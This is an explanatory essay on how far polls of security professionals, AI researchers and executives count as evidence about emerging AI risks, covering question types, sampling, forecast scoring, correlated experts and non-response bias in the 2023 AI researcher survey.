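# Can practitioner opinion surveys serve as evidence about emerging AI risks?

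## Who is surveyed about AI risk, and what are they asked?

A practitioner survey is a poll of people who work with a technology or defend against it. Security companies, consultancies, publishers and academic groups run many such polls about artificial intelligence (AI), and journalists, managers and policymakers cite the results as signs of emerging AI risks. Most respondents are security professionals, who defend organisations against attack; AI researchers, who build and study the systems; or executives, who decide what their companies spend and are accountable for their losses.

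*Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (Markovic, 2026) describes a poll of 209 security professionals that the publisher O'Reilly ran in September 2026. In the past year, 55% had encountered AI-generated phishing, which is fraudulent messages designed to extract passwords or money. Over half said that co-workers at least occasionally put sensitive data into AI tools the company had not approved. Respondents can observe such things first-hand in their own organisation, but they have no such knowledge of a competitor's network, a break-in that nobody noticed, or what an AI laboratory will release next spring.

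In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report answers from 2,778 AI researchers surveyed in October 2023. Asked about the area of AI they had worked in longest, 60% said progress had been faster in the second half of their time there, while 17% said it had been faster in the first half. Researchers have inside knowledge of how AI capabilities are progressing, but they don't have the same knowledge of whether criminals will take up a new capability or how regulators will respond to it. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting".

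Executives see budgets and losses, but they mostly learn about attacks from their staff. PwC's *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026) polled 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries, and 84% of the security and finance leaders among them expected their cybersecurity budget to rise. Some of them set that budget, so they should know. Executives and defenders overlap, since a chief information security officer is both, but a respondent's role still seems to affect the answers. Exposure to quantum computing, which may one day break current encryption, came seventh among the threats that PwC's respondents felt least prepared for, while the security chiefs put it fourth among their top concerns.

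### Four kinds of question

Pollsters ask respondents four different kinds of question: how worried they are, which risk they rank first, what has already happened to them, and how likely an event is by a given date. Headlines often fail to distinguish between the answers.

Worry is the easiest thing to ask about. In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 92% of respondents were concerned about the security implications of AI agents (software that carries out tasks on a user's behalf) across their workforce. Such an answer includes no date, threshold, or reason for the worry. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. Respondents might have meant that the scenario was likely, that it would be disastrous, or both, and Grace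 and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate these.

In a ranking question, the pollster offers a list and asks which item comes first. At the start of 2026, the security news site Dark Reading asked its readers to pick the year's top attack vector, and 48% chose agentic AI and autonomous systems, according to Kiteworks' *Agentic AI*. A rank is relative, so respondents can put a threat first even if they think everything on the list is improbable. The result also depends on what is listed. According to OODA Loop's *2026* (2026), Dark Reading offered four options, the predictions that experts had most often sent to its reporters the month before, so readers could not choose a threat that few of those experts had mentioned.

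Questions about experience ask what has already happened. In a typical result, given on SANS's *SEC536*, the page for a course in testing the security of AI systems, 78% of organisations reported confirmed or suspected AI-enabled attacks in the past year. Such answers are the closest a survey comes to an incident record, but this figure combines forensic findings with hunches.

Other surveys ask for probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% probability that this would happen in 2030 or earlier. Researchers can later score that forecast against published measurements, which they can't do with an answer like "concerned".

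Even within one sample, the attacks that respondents encounter most can differ from the ones that concern them most. AI-generated phishing was the AI attack that O'Reilly's respondents encountered most often, yet only a quarter of them listed it among their top concerns, while 49% listed data leaking through commercial AI tools. O'Reilly's Mike Loukides suspects this is because phishing is familiar, since employees are trained to spot it and filters catch many of the messages. The security company Bitdefender found a similar split in a poll of more than 1,200 professionals, which SC Media's *Cybersecurity professionals cite agentic AI, LLMs, and cloud infrastructure breaches* (2026) summarises. In that poll, 59.2% confirmed AI-driven social engineering, in which an attacker manipulates a person, but the top AI concern, at 55.9%, was malware that uses AI to rewrite itself.

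People can reasonably worry most about something they have not yet encountered and get used to something they encounter every week, so these findings are consistent. But in both polls, it would be a mistake to read the worry figure as a count of attacks, or the count as a forecast.

### How pollsters collect the answers

The cheapest method is the open reader poll. A website posts a question, and visitors who care enough choose an answer. Nobody knows how many people saw the question but didn't answer.

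Polls at conferences and public talks work in much the same way, except that the audience has chosen the subject by turning up. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll of an audience at Harvard University, using a question adapted from Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers. It asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Before the event, the audience's median answer fell in the 40–60% band, while the researchers' median had been 5%. Self-selection probably accounts for a good part of the gap, though the Harvard organisers also changed the wording, offered bands instead of free numbers, and asked more than two years later.

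Companies that want to survey a thousand managers in several countries within a few weeks often use a commercial panel. A market research firm keeps a list of people who have agreed to answer surveys, usually for a small reward, screens them by job title and sells the completed questionnaires to a sponsor. Reader polls, audience polls and commercial panels all produce opt-in samples, which means that respondents chose themselves or joined a panel, and no one can calculate a given practitioner's chance of being included.

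Academic surveyors more often begin with a sampling frame, the list of people from whom they draw respondents. Grace explains in *FAQ* that, for the 2023 researcher survey, her team wrote to everyone who had published at six leading AI venues and whose contact details it could find, around 20,000 people. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that worried researchers would have no special reason to reply. The team paid respondents about $50 each, and 15% of those invited responded.

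A smaller study may recruit by expertise. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds, see each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and may revise their own. Its 272 participants each needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The organisers invited 826 experts through the two recruitment channels where they could track replies, and 163 of them completed the survey.

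Finally, a few organisations survey the same panel repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans monthly rounds through 2028. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement, lists over 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. LEAP also surveys 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

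Surveying the same people again, rather than drawing a fresh sample each year, means that a change in the average reflects changed opinions rather than different respondents. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, for example, the panel's experts raised their average estimate of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale where credit cards rate a 7 and the rise of humans a 10. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated this change using only panelists who had answered both times.

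### What people do with the results

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that when the results of the 2023 researcher survey came out, news outlets ran similar headlines about researchers seeing a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

Managers and officials also use surveys to set priorities. In the Delphi study, experts rated 24 domains of AI risk so that others could decide which to tackle first. Vendors encourage the same use of much weaker surveys. Kiteworks, which sells data security products, wrote that the Dark Reading reader poll "should stop every security leader in their tracks".

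A third use of surveys is to supply a starting probability: someone with no better figure takes the median answer and adjusts it as evidence arrives. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats expert surveys as one way to estimate the probability or timing of AI milestones, but warns that the choice of respondents and the wording of questions can bias the result. Grace defends the practice by arguing that policy decisions already rest on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guesses of whoever is deciding. She would still treat the numbers as rough estimates, and more as a reason for closer analysis than as a basis for acting on the exact figures.

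The most demanding use of a survey is as an input to a risk model. A company might estimate that a certain AI-enabled fraud would cost it $10 million, and take from a survey a 5% chance of suffering one this year. The expected loss is 0.05 × $10 million, or $500,000, and the company might spend up to that much on complete protection. If the true chance is 1%, the expected loss is only $100,000, and the company could have spent five times too much. Such a model needs a probability, a period and an amount of harm. The percentage of managers who are worried doesn't provide these, however large the sample. The Delphi study's experts provided something close, estimating how probability was spread across levels of harm over five years.

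### How to score a forecast

A probability is of little use as a prediction unless someone can later determine whether the event happened, so forecasters write resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding this. The statement "AI will transform cybercrime" has no such criteria. Because people use "artificial general intelligence" in many senses, the Forecasting Research Institute defined it as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks involved, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute did not expect this definition to settle every dispute, so the event counts as having happened once more than half of the panelists agree that it has.

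Calibration and the Brier score are two common ways to judge a forecaster once outcomes are known. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, about 70% of the things a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely happen. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

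In an invented example, three analysts forecast each month for ten months whether a national cyber agency will issue an alert about AI-written malware. The agency issues an alert in seven of the ten months.

| Analyst | Forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% every month | 0.21 |
| Ben | 100% every month | 0.30 |
| Chen | 90% in the seven months with an alert, 20% in the other three | 0.019 |

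Ana scores 0.09 in each month with an alert and 0.49 in each month without, for an average of 0.21. Ben is perfect seven times and as wrong as possible three times, so he does worse than someone who says 50% every month and scores 0.25. Ana is perfectly calibrated, but Chen's forecasts are far more useful because Chen can tell which months are more likely to have an alert. A well-calibrated forecaster may know only how often alerts happen on average.

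### A share of respondents is not a probability

If 60% of respondents expect X, that figure is the share of people who hold this view, not the probability of X, which could be much higher or lower.

For rare and serious harms, a yes-or-no question about what people expect doesn't record how likely they think the harm is, which is the information that matters. Suppose 60 of 100 respondents put the chance of some attack at 55% and the other 40 put it at 5%. If asked whether they expect the attack, 60% would say yes, but the average estimate across all 100 is 35%. If all 100 put the chance at 10%, the poll would report that 0% expect the attack. A risk of that size can still justify precautions, just as most homeowners buy fire insurance although hardly any expect a fire this year.

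A single set of answers to the researcher survey produced several different percentages. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. For the extremely bad outcome, with human extinction as the example, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 9%. Of the respondents, 58% gave it at least a 5% chance and 38% gave it at least 10%. Any of these four figures could appear in a headline, but only the median and the mean are probabilities, while the other two are shares of respondents.

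Professional forecasters also misreport what survey respondents were asked. *Introducing LEAP* originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The experts had actually predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that "rapid" best described what had happened. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that, similarly, a candidate forecast to take 55% of the vote could easily have an 80% or 90% chance of winning the election.

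*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, describes a related confusion between the chance of rapid progress and the chance that the panel declares it. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening, and that the panel would announce it 90% of the time if it happened and 20% of the time if it didn't. The chance of an announcement is then 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or about 36%, well above the 23% chance the expert gives to rapid progress itself.

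The institute corrected its wording but defended the question, arguing that people may disagree by 2030 about which scenario came true and that a panel vote would at least provide a way to score the forecasts. titotal accepted this but wanted the plain question asked too, partly because it was unclear which question the panelists thought they were answering. One panelist, the superforecaster David Mathers, admitted answering the wrong one.

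## When does an opinion count as evidence about a future risk?

A poll result is evidence of a risk only if that result would have been less likely without the risk. Security professionals may be worried because they see a danger coming or because worrying is part of their job, and their answers would look the same in both cases. Anyone using a poll as evidence therefore has to estimate how often practitioners would give the same answers if there were no danger.

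The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a survey result counts for or against a claim about a future risk. It is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the same result if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the result carries no information about the claim. To update a starting probability, one converts it into odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio, and converts the product back into a probability.

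In an invented example, a company estimates a 20% chance that AI-enabled attacks on firms like it will rise sharply next year, then reads that a majority of security professionals are worried about such attacks. Suppose the probability of finding a majority worried is 0.9 if attacks are going to rise sharply and 0.7 if they aren't, since professionals worry about many things that never happen. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.7, or 1.29. The starting odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and the new odds are 0.25 × 1.29 = 0.32. The new probability is about 24%, only four percentage points above the company's original estimate.

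How far the headline should move the company's estimate depends mostly on the 0.7, the probability that a majority would be worried even if attacks weren't going to rise. Headlines don't include that number. If it were only 0.1, the ratio would be 9 and the same headline would raise the estimate from 20% to 69%. With the original numbers, a poll in which most professionals were not worried would have been more informative than the one the company read. That result has a probability of 0.1 if attacks will rise and 0.3 if they won't, so it would have lowered the estimate from 20% to about 8%.

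Near-unanimous worry can be almost useless as evidence. In Darktrace's survey, 92% of respondents were concerned about AI agents, but that is not necessarily a stronger warning than a bare majority would be, because defenders are supposed to take new technology seriously and lose nothing by ticking "concerned". Suppose the probability that at least 90% of respondents in a poll like this are concerned is 0.95 if agents are about to cause serious harm, and 0.93 if they are not. A reader who thought serious harm was 20% likely before seeing such a result should then think it 20.3% likely. The result would be more informative if the same people were usually calm, or if their concern about agents had jumped since the previous year while their concern about other threats stayed flat, although a jump might only mean that they had all read the same alarming story.

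### Shared sources shrink the sample

Suppose ten defenders are all worried, each with the same probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. If they formed their views independently, their likelihood ratios multiply. Ten ratios of 1.29 multiply to about 12, which raises the company's estimate from 20% to 76%. If nine of the ten are repeating what the tenth wrote in a newsletter, their answers add no evidence and the estimate should stay at 24%.

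The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), worked out the general rule. Let H be a hypothesis that two experts, X and Y, both believe. The likelihood ratio for their joint belief splits into two factors:

P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false) × P(Y believes H | X does, H true) / P(Y believes H | X does, H false)

If Y is as likely to agree with X when H is false as when H is true, the factor for Y equals 1 and drops out. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y adds no evidence even if Y agrees with X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same whether X is right or wrong.

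When one person (Y) agrees with another (X), Y's opinion adds evidence only if Y had some chance of catching X's mistake. Y might have seen the evidence separately, or might have gone through X's reasons and looked for objections that X had missed. For example, an analyst who reads a vendor's warning and then searches their own company's logs for the attack adds evidence, even though the warning prompted the search.

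The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, one may treat experts' opinions as independent and count how many hold each view. Goldman rejected this because people in the same field so often take their views, directly or indirectly, from some third expert or group. Not assuming independence seems safer for AI polls, whose respondents could easily have read the same few incident reports. A small group can therefore outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable and less dependent on each other.

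Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed how quickly dependence uses up a sample. In the simplest case, *n* equally good experts each estimate a quantity, and the errors of any two have the same correlation, *r*. Together they are worth as much as this number of independent experts:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

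With 1,500 respondents and a correlation of 0.1, the denominator is 1 + 1,499 × 0.1 = 150.9, and the effective sample size is about 10. Recruiting more people barely helps, because the effective sample size can't exceed 1/*r*, which is 10 here. The table uses the sizes of the O'Reilly poll (209), a hypothetical poll (1,500), and the 2023 researcher survey (2,778).

| Respondents | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.6 |
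|---|---|---|---|
| 209 | 68 | 9.6 | 1.7 |
| 1,500 | 94 | 9.9 | 1.7 |
| 2,778 | 97 | 10.0 | 1.7 |

The researcher survey has more than thirteen times as many respondents as the O'Reilly poll, but at a correlation of 0.1, the extra respondents add the equivalent of less than half an independent expert. These correlations are illustrative. We can't measure *r* from a single poll about a single future event, because every respondent's estimate will be too high or too low relative to the same outcome.

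A survey's margin of error describes how closely the sample matches the opinion of the whole profession. For 1,500 people drawn at random, it is about 2.5 percentage points, whether or not the profession is right about the risk. If the profession is wrong, a larger sample would only measure its mistaken opinion more precisely.

Correlations among experts in other fields have often been far above 0.1. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) cites figures of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. In one study it describes, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast the magazine's annual sales of advertising pages. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, so by the formula they were equivalent to about 1.6 independent forecasters. That figure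 is probably too low, because good forecasters also agree when they are right, and the formula concerns only their errors.

Broomell and Budescu treat each expert's opinion as a weighted average of the available clues plus random error. In their model, two experts agree more closely when the clues point the same way and when both experts weight them similarly. Similar training and shared data therefore produce agreement even among people who have never spoken to each other.

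A survey is better evidence when its respondents know different things. Broomell and Budescu cite a result by the decision researcher Robin Hogarth that the average correlation between experts matters as much to a group's accuracy as the average accuracy of its members. Adding an expert who lowers the correlation can therefore improve the group's accuracy more than adding a better-informed one who repeats the others. A pollster with money to survey another thousand security managers might learn more from a few dozen fraud investigators, malware analysts and people who run takedowns of criminal forums.

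### When to trust an expert's intuition

Respondents can be independent and still have no way of knowing the answer. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. They had expected to disagree. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under time pressure without comparing options. Kahneman had assessed officer candidates for the Israeli army and felt sure he knew who would do well, but then saw statistics showing that the assessments predicted almost nothing.

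Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict what happens next, and the person must have learned those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, because early signs exist and the nurses had seen many sick infants. A trader's feeling about a share deserves less trust, since any public sign that it was about to rise would already have raised its price. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasts in the same class as stock picks, citing Philip Tetlock's long study, in which experts did no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers.

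People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. One of their examples is an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling the patients' tongues without washing hands in between, which infected them and made the hunches seem correct.

Security professionals meet both conditions for part of their work. Those who sort suspicious emails all day see many cases and often find out soon afterwards which ones were harmless. Their feedback is still lopsided, because they learn about false alarms but not about break-ins that nobody noticed. Predicting next year's threats is harder to learn, because they get one try a year, attackers change their methods in response to defences, and if the predicted attack never arrives, they can credit their own precautions. Their judgment that an email is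 malicious therefore deserves much more trust than their prediction of which attack will dominate next year.

AI researchers get quick feedback on experiments, so their hunches about whether a training method will work may well reflect skill. They have had no comparable practice at forecasting AI's effects on society over thirty years, and nobody will ever get useful feedback on a forecast of human extinction. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for this pattern, in which professionals are skilled at some tasks but not at neighbouring ones, and the boundary is hard for them or anyone else to find. Auditors, for instance, can be good with hard data such as accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

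Executives are in the weakest position to predict attacks. Any one company suffers few large breaches, so its executives have little to learn from. They also hear about most attacks from their staff, which means a survey of both groups may partly count the staff's opinions twice.

Asking respondents how sure they are doesn't solve the problem. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how consistent a person's information is, rather than how good it is, so repetitive, flimsy evidence tends to make people too confident. A manager who has read the same story about AI malware on ten websites has this kind of evidence.

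The two conditions apply to intuitive judgments. A respondent who built a model from data could do better, but most surveys leave no time for that. Grace estimates that the researcher survey takes about 15 minutes, and its questions range from the automation of jobs to human extinction.

Where cues are weak, a simple statistical rule may do better than a human judge. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared the two. The rules did better in 63 studies, the humans in 8, and there was no difference in the other 65. Much of the rules' advantage came from consistency, since people given the same case twice often reach different conclusions. For a question such as how much phishing to expect next year, a trend line through past incident counts may therefore predict as well as a poll, or better.

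### Should policy rest on guesses?

The value of surveys is most disputed for human extinction, which has no trend line. Grace, who has led the researcher surveys since 2016, accepts that the answers are not reliable forecasts. She writes that individual predictions differ so widely that respondents must on average be fairly inaccurate, although the group's combined judgment might still be good.

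One of her two reasons for collecting the guesses anyway is that people have often assumed or asserted that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. If that were true, the public would have good reason to feel reassured, but the survey almost certainly wouldn't have produced a median estimate of 5%. The median is therefore very strong evidence against the claim. This argument holds even if respondents share sources or forecast poorly, because the claim is about what researchers think, and the survey asked them. If they had all picked up the worry from the same book, they would still be worried.

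Grace goes further and argues that this worry makes a case for serious investigation. Her argument requires the researchers' opinions to carry at least some information about the danger itself, though perhaps not much, since the effort of investigating is small compared with the harm in question.

Her other reason is that policy rests on guesses anyway, whether a government rushes a technology or regulates it.

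In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the use of such probabilities in public policy and ask how a forecaster could justify one to a sceptic. An insurer can point to past accidents among similar drivers, but no set of past events resembles extinction caused by AI. Nobody has observed a catastrophic asteroid strike either, but astronomers can use physics to estimate the chance of one from thousands of small impacts. No comparable theory covers technological progress and how governments respond to it. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgments, which vary widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, even though the participants had spent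 much of the time trying to persuade each other.

A good track record would normally help to choose between such estimates, but Narayanan and Kapoor show why it can't for very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a forecast below 1%. This forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Yet for any event with a true probability below 1%, this adds at most 0.0001 (0.01²) to the expected Brier score, and only one event in a hundred is that unlikely if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The difference is so small compared with the random variation in scores that, by their calculation, it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell the two apart with confidence.

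Narayanan and Kapoor also don't expect averaging to correct the estimates, since forecasters may share the same biases. People often go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and they may also find it easy to believe that AI could end it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers should ignore aggregate numbers from surveys of researchers.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Grace doesn't want governments to act on the exact figures. Narayanan and Kapoor have little objection to using estimates only to signal that some experts consider the risk significant, though they doubt that this requires numbers. They mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, offered a 15% chance of AI doom as a sign of techno-optimism.

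The underlying dispute is about what a government should do when nobody has a justified estimate of the risk. Grace compares the survey with the private guess of an official who has to decide anyway, and even a poor survey may be better than that guess. Narayanan and Kapoor hold the survey to the standard of justification that a democratic government owes people before it restricts their freedom, which the survey doesn't meet. They put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, so they examine why forecasters might overestimate the risk and set aside why they might underestimate it.

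Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader who commented on the essay asked how they could know this if the risk was so hard to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor favoured policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The commenter agreed, but wanted policies that also help if the risk is high. The objection is fair, because an unreliable estimate is as poor a reason for confidence that restrictions are unnecessary as it is for imposing them.

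Narayanan and Kapoor have since made their case without relying on a probability of doom. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they don't try to quantify probabilities. They offer predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like earlier technologies, and they want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience against catastrophes. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they base their argument about misuse on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on society's ability to build resilience. Practitioners can observe some of these factors, so a survey could contribute to their approach even though they would ignore its estimate of extinction risk.

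The 2024 essay still endorses forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, where events recur often enough for a forecaster to build a meaningful track record. Predicting next year's losses from AI-enabled fraud is more like estimating car insurance claims than estimating the risk of extinction, provided the poll asks for a number.

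## Who answers these surveys, and who is missing?

Respondents can be skilled and independent but atypical of their profession. If the people who skip a survey hold different views from those who answer it, the results have non-response bias. Dark Reading could not tell who skipped its poll on the threats of 2026. Grace's team kept a list of everyone invited to the 2023 researcher survey and could look up some of those who did not reply.

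### How a reader poll became a survey of 500 security chiefs

Dark Reading's readers chose among four predictions that experts had submitted. SecureAuth, which sells access-control software, gives the full result under the heading "Most Likely to Happen in 2026". Attacks involving agentic AI got 48%, deepfake threats 29%, boards treating cybersecurity as a priority 13%, and the adoption of passwordless login 10%.

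Only two of the poll's four options were threats, and neither was ransomware or stolen passwords, so the poll can't show how agentic AI compares with them. If readers were asked which prediction was most likely to come true, the poll also can't show how harmful they expected agentic AI attacks to be.

OODA Loop, SecureAuth and Kiteworks all leave out the number of votes. As few as 31 votes, split 15, 9, 4 and 3, would produce these percentages. The real number is probably much higher, but even if there were 10,000 votes, we wouldn't know who cast them. A trade site's readers presumably include salespeople, students and journalists as well as defenders.

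Other sites then changed the poll's details when they reported it. Kiteworks described the readers as "cybersecurity professionals" and their answer as the "single most dangerous attack vector". Further down the same page, it said the 48% believed agentic AI would be the dominant vector for cybercrime by the end of the year. SecureAuth wrote that the 48% expected AI agents to become the primary *targets* of attacks, which is a different prediction. The news site Claw Times took the figure from Kiteworks instead of the original poll.

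CallSphere, a company that sells AI voice agents, makes the largest changes to the description of who responded. Its *2026 Is the Year Agentic AI Becomes the Top Attack Surface* describes the readers as "48% of CISOs", or chief information security officers. A second CallSphere page, titled *Dark Reading* after its supposed source, attributes the 48% to a survey of 500 CISOs and security leaders in North America and Europe. CallSphere may have mixed in details from another survey. OODA Loop's account of the poll mentions only readers, with no sample of 500 and no screening by job.

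These changes make the figure look like much better evidence than it is. A random sample of 500 security chiefs would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, but nobody can calculate one for an unknown number of readers who chose to respond. The repetition also makes one poll look like several. A manager who finds the 48% on five websites has still found only one poll, because the websites would repeat the figure whether or not it was accurate, which makes them what Goldman would call non-discriminating reflectors.

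Even the original votes were not very independent of the experts, who had supplied all four options, so the readers' agreement adds little to the experts' predictions. SecureAuth, whose chief executive Dark Reading had quoted in its coverage of the predictions, then presented the poll as confirming "what many security leaders have been anticipating".

### The researcher survey's invitation list

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from papers published the year before at five leading AI conferences and in one journal. They found email addresses for 20,066 of these people, but 1,607 of the addresses failed. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 answered.

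In a pilot, the team offered $50 to 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered the money to everyone. Payment helps reduce bias as well as increase responses, because it gives people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part. The team also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders.

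Some people weren't invited to answer, so even a 100% response rate wouldn't have included them. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that the survey team had left out the conferences devoted to AI ethics. Engineers who build AI products but don't publish papers were missing too.

A response rate of 15% is normal for this kind of survey. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for lists of over 20,000 people was around 10%. Some surveys have much lower rates. For *AI and Peer Review 2025*, IOP Publishing contacted 30,570 researchers and 348 responded, or about 1%. A survey with a normal 15% response rate can still mislead, because the other 85% could in principle hold any view.

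### The worst case

Let *r* be the response rate and *p* the share of respondents who hold some view. Among the people who didn't respond, the share could be anything from 0% to 100%. The true share among everyone invited therefore lies between these two values:

lowest = *r* × *p*

highest = *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*)

About 15% of the people invited responded to the survey, and 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Because the nonrespondents' views are unknown, the true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 8.7% to 93.6%. The width of this range depends only on the response rate, so inviting ten times as many people would leave it at 85 percentage points if 15% of them responded.

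Neither end of the range is believable. The true share could be 8.7% only if every researcher who would have given 5% or more answered, and 93.6% only if every researcher who would have given less than 5% answered. It is more useful to calculate the true share under different assumptions about how much more likely the concerned researchers (those at 5% or more) were to answer than the others.

| Concerned researchers' likelihood of answering, compared with others | Concerned who answered | Others who answered | True share concerned |
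|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 15% | 15% | 58% |
| 1.37 times | 17% | 13% | 50% |
| 2 times | 21% | 11% | 41% |
| 3 times | 28% | 9% | 31% |
| 10 times | 72% | 7% | 12% |

The median of 5% is fairly sensitive to who answers. If researchers who put the risk of extinction at 5% or higher were just over 1.37 times as likely to respond as other researchers, they would make up less than half of the field, and the true median would be below 5%. A true median of 3% would make little difference to most readers, though. The finding that many AI researchers take the possibility of extinction seriously is much more robust. Even if the concerned researchers were ten times as likely to respond, they would still make up about one in eight researchers, enough to refute the claim that nobody in the field worries.

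### What narrows the range

People who quit partway through can't have changed the result much. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Grace considers the most pessimistic case, in which the least concerned people were the 5% who left early and another 5% who skipped the second question about extinction. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is 5%, the same as the reported median.

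The median doesn't seem to depend on respondents with a strong interest in the subject either. The team asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The lowest option was "very little", with the example "I can't remember thinking about this". Among people who chose that or "a little", the median chance of human extinction or a similar loss of power was also 5%. These people are very unlikely to have taken the survey out of an existing commitment to AI risk. Only 10.3% of all respondents chose "a great deal".

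Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, and found that some groups were less likely to respond. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited.

The groups mostly agreed about the risk, so differences of this size are not very worrying. The median chance given to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both industry and academia. Among researchers with at least 1,000 citations, 59.0% put the chance at 5% or more, almost the same as in the whole sample. The figure was 48.0% among people who had spent twenty years or more in their field. Women thought both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes were less likely, but they made up only about one in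 ten of those invited. People in Asia were slightly less likely to respond, and respondents who had studied there gave a higher median, 10%, so the lower response rate would have made the survey's results look less alarming.

### The researchers who never opened the survey

Critics reply that unconcerned researchers may never have opened the survey. This objection is serious because 15,189 non-respondents, or 97%, never opened it, while only 492 opened it and left without answering anything. The low drop-out rate is therefore only indirect evidence about those who never opened it.

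Grace argues that if questions about extinction put people off, more respondents would have quit on reaching them. Few did, so she doubts that many people stayed away because they expected such questions. That inference is a bit weak, because someone halfway through a survey that pays $50 has a reason to continue that someone deleting an email from a stranger doesn't have.

The vague invitation is better evidence, since people can't easily avoid questions they don't know about. But recipients could still have guessed the topic, because the emails named some of the researchers and their organisations and linked to earlier rounds, which had received a lot of publicity. In 2022, Grace had tried invitations with different logos and affiliations, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about extinction from AI. Response rates were similar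 across logos, and the affiliations made no systematic difference, but she says this wasn't a careful experiment.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined to take the survey because many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Mitchell ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who email her asking for more work. She suspected that the survey attracted junior people and those keen to be heard.

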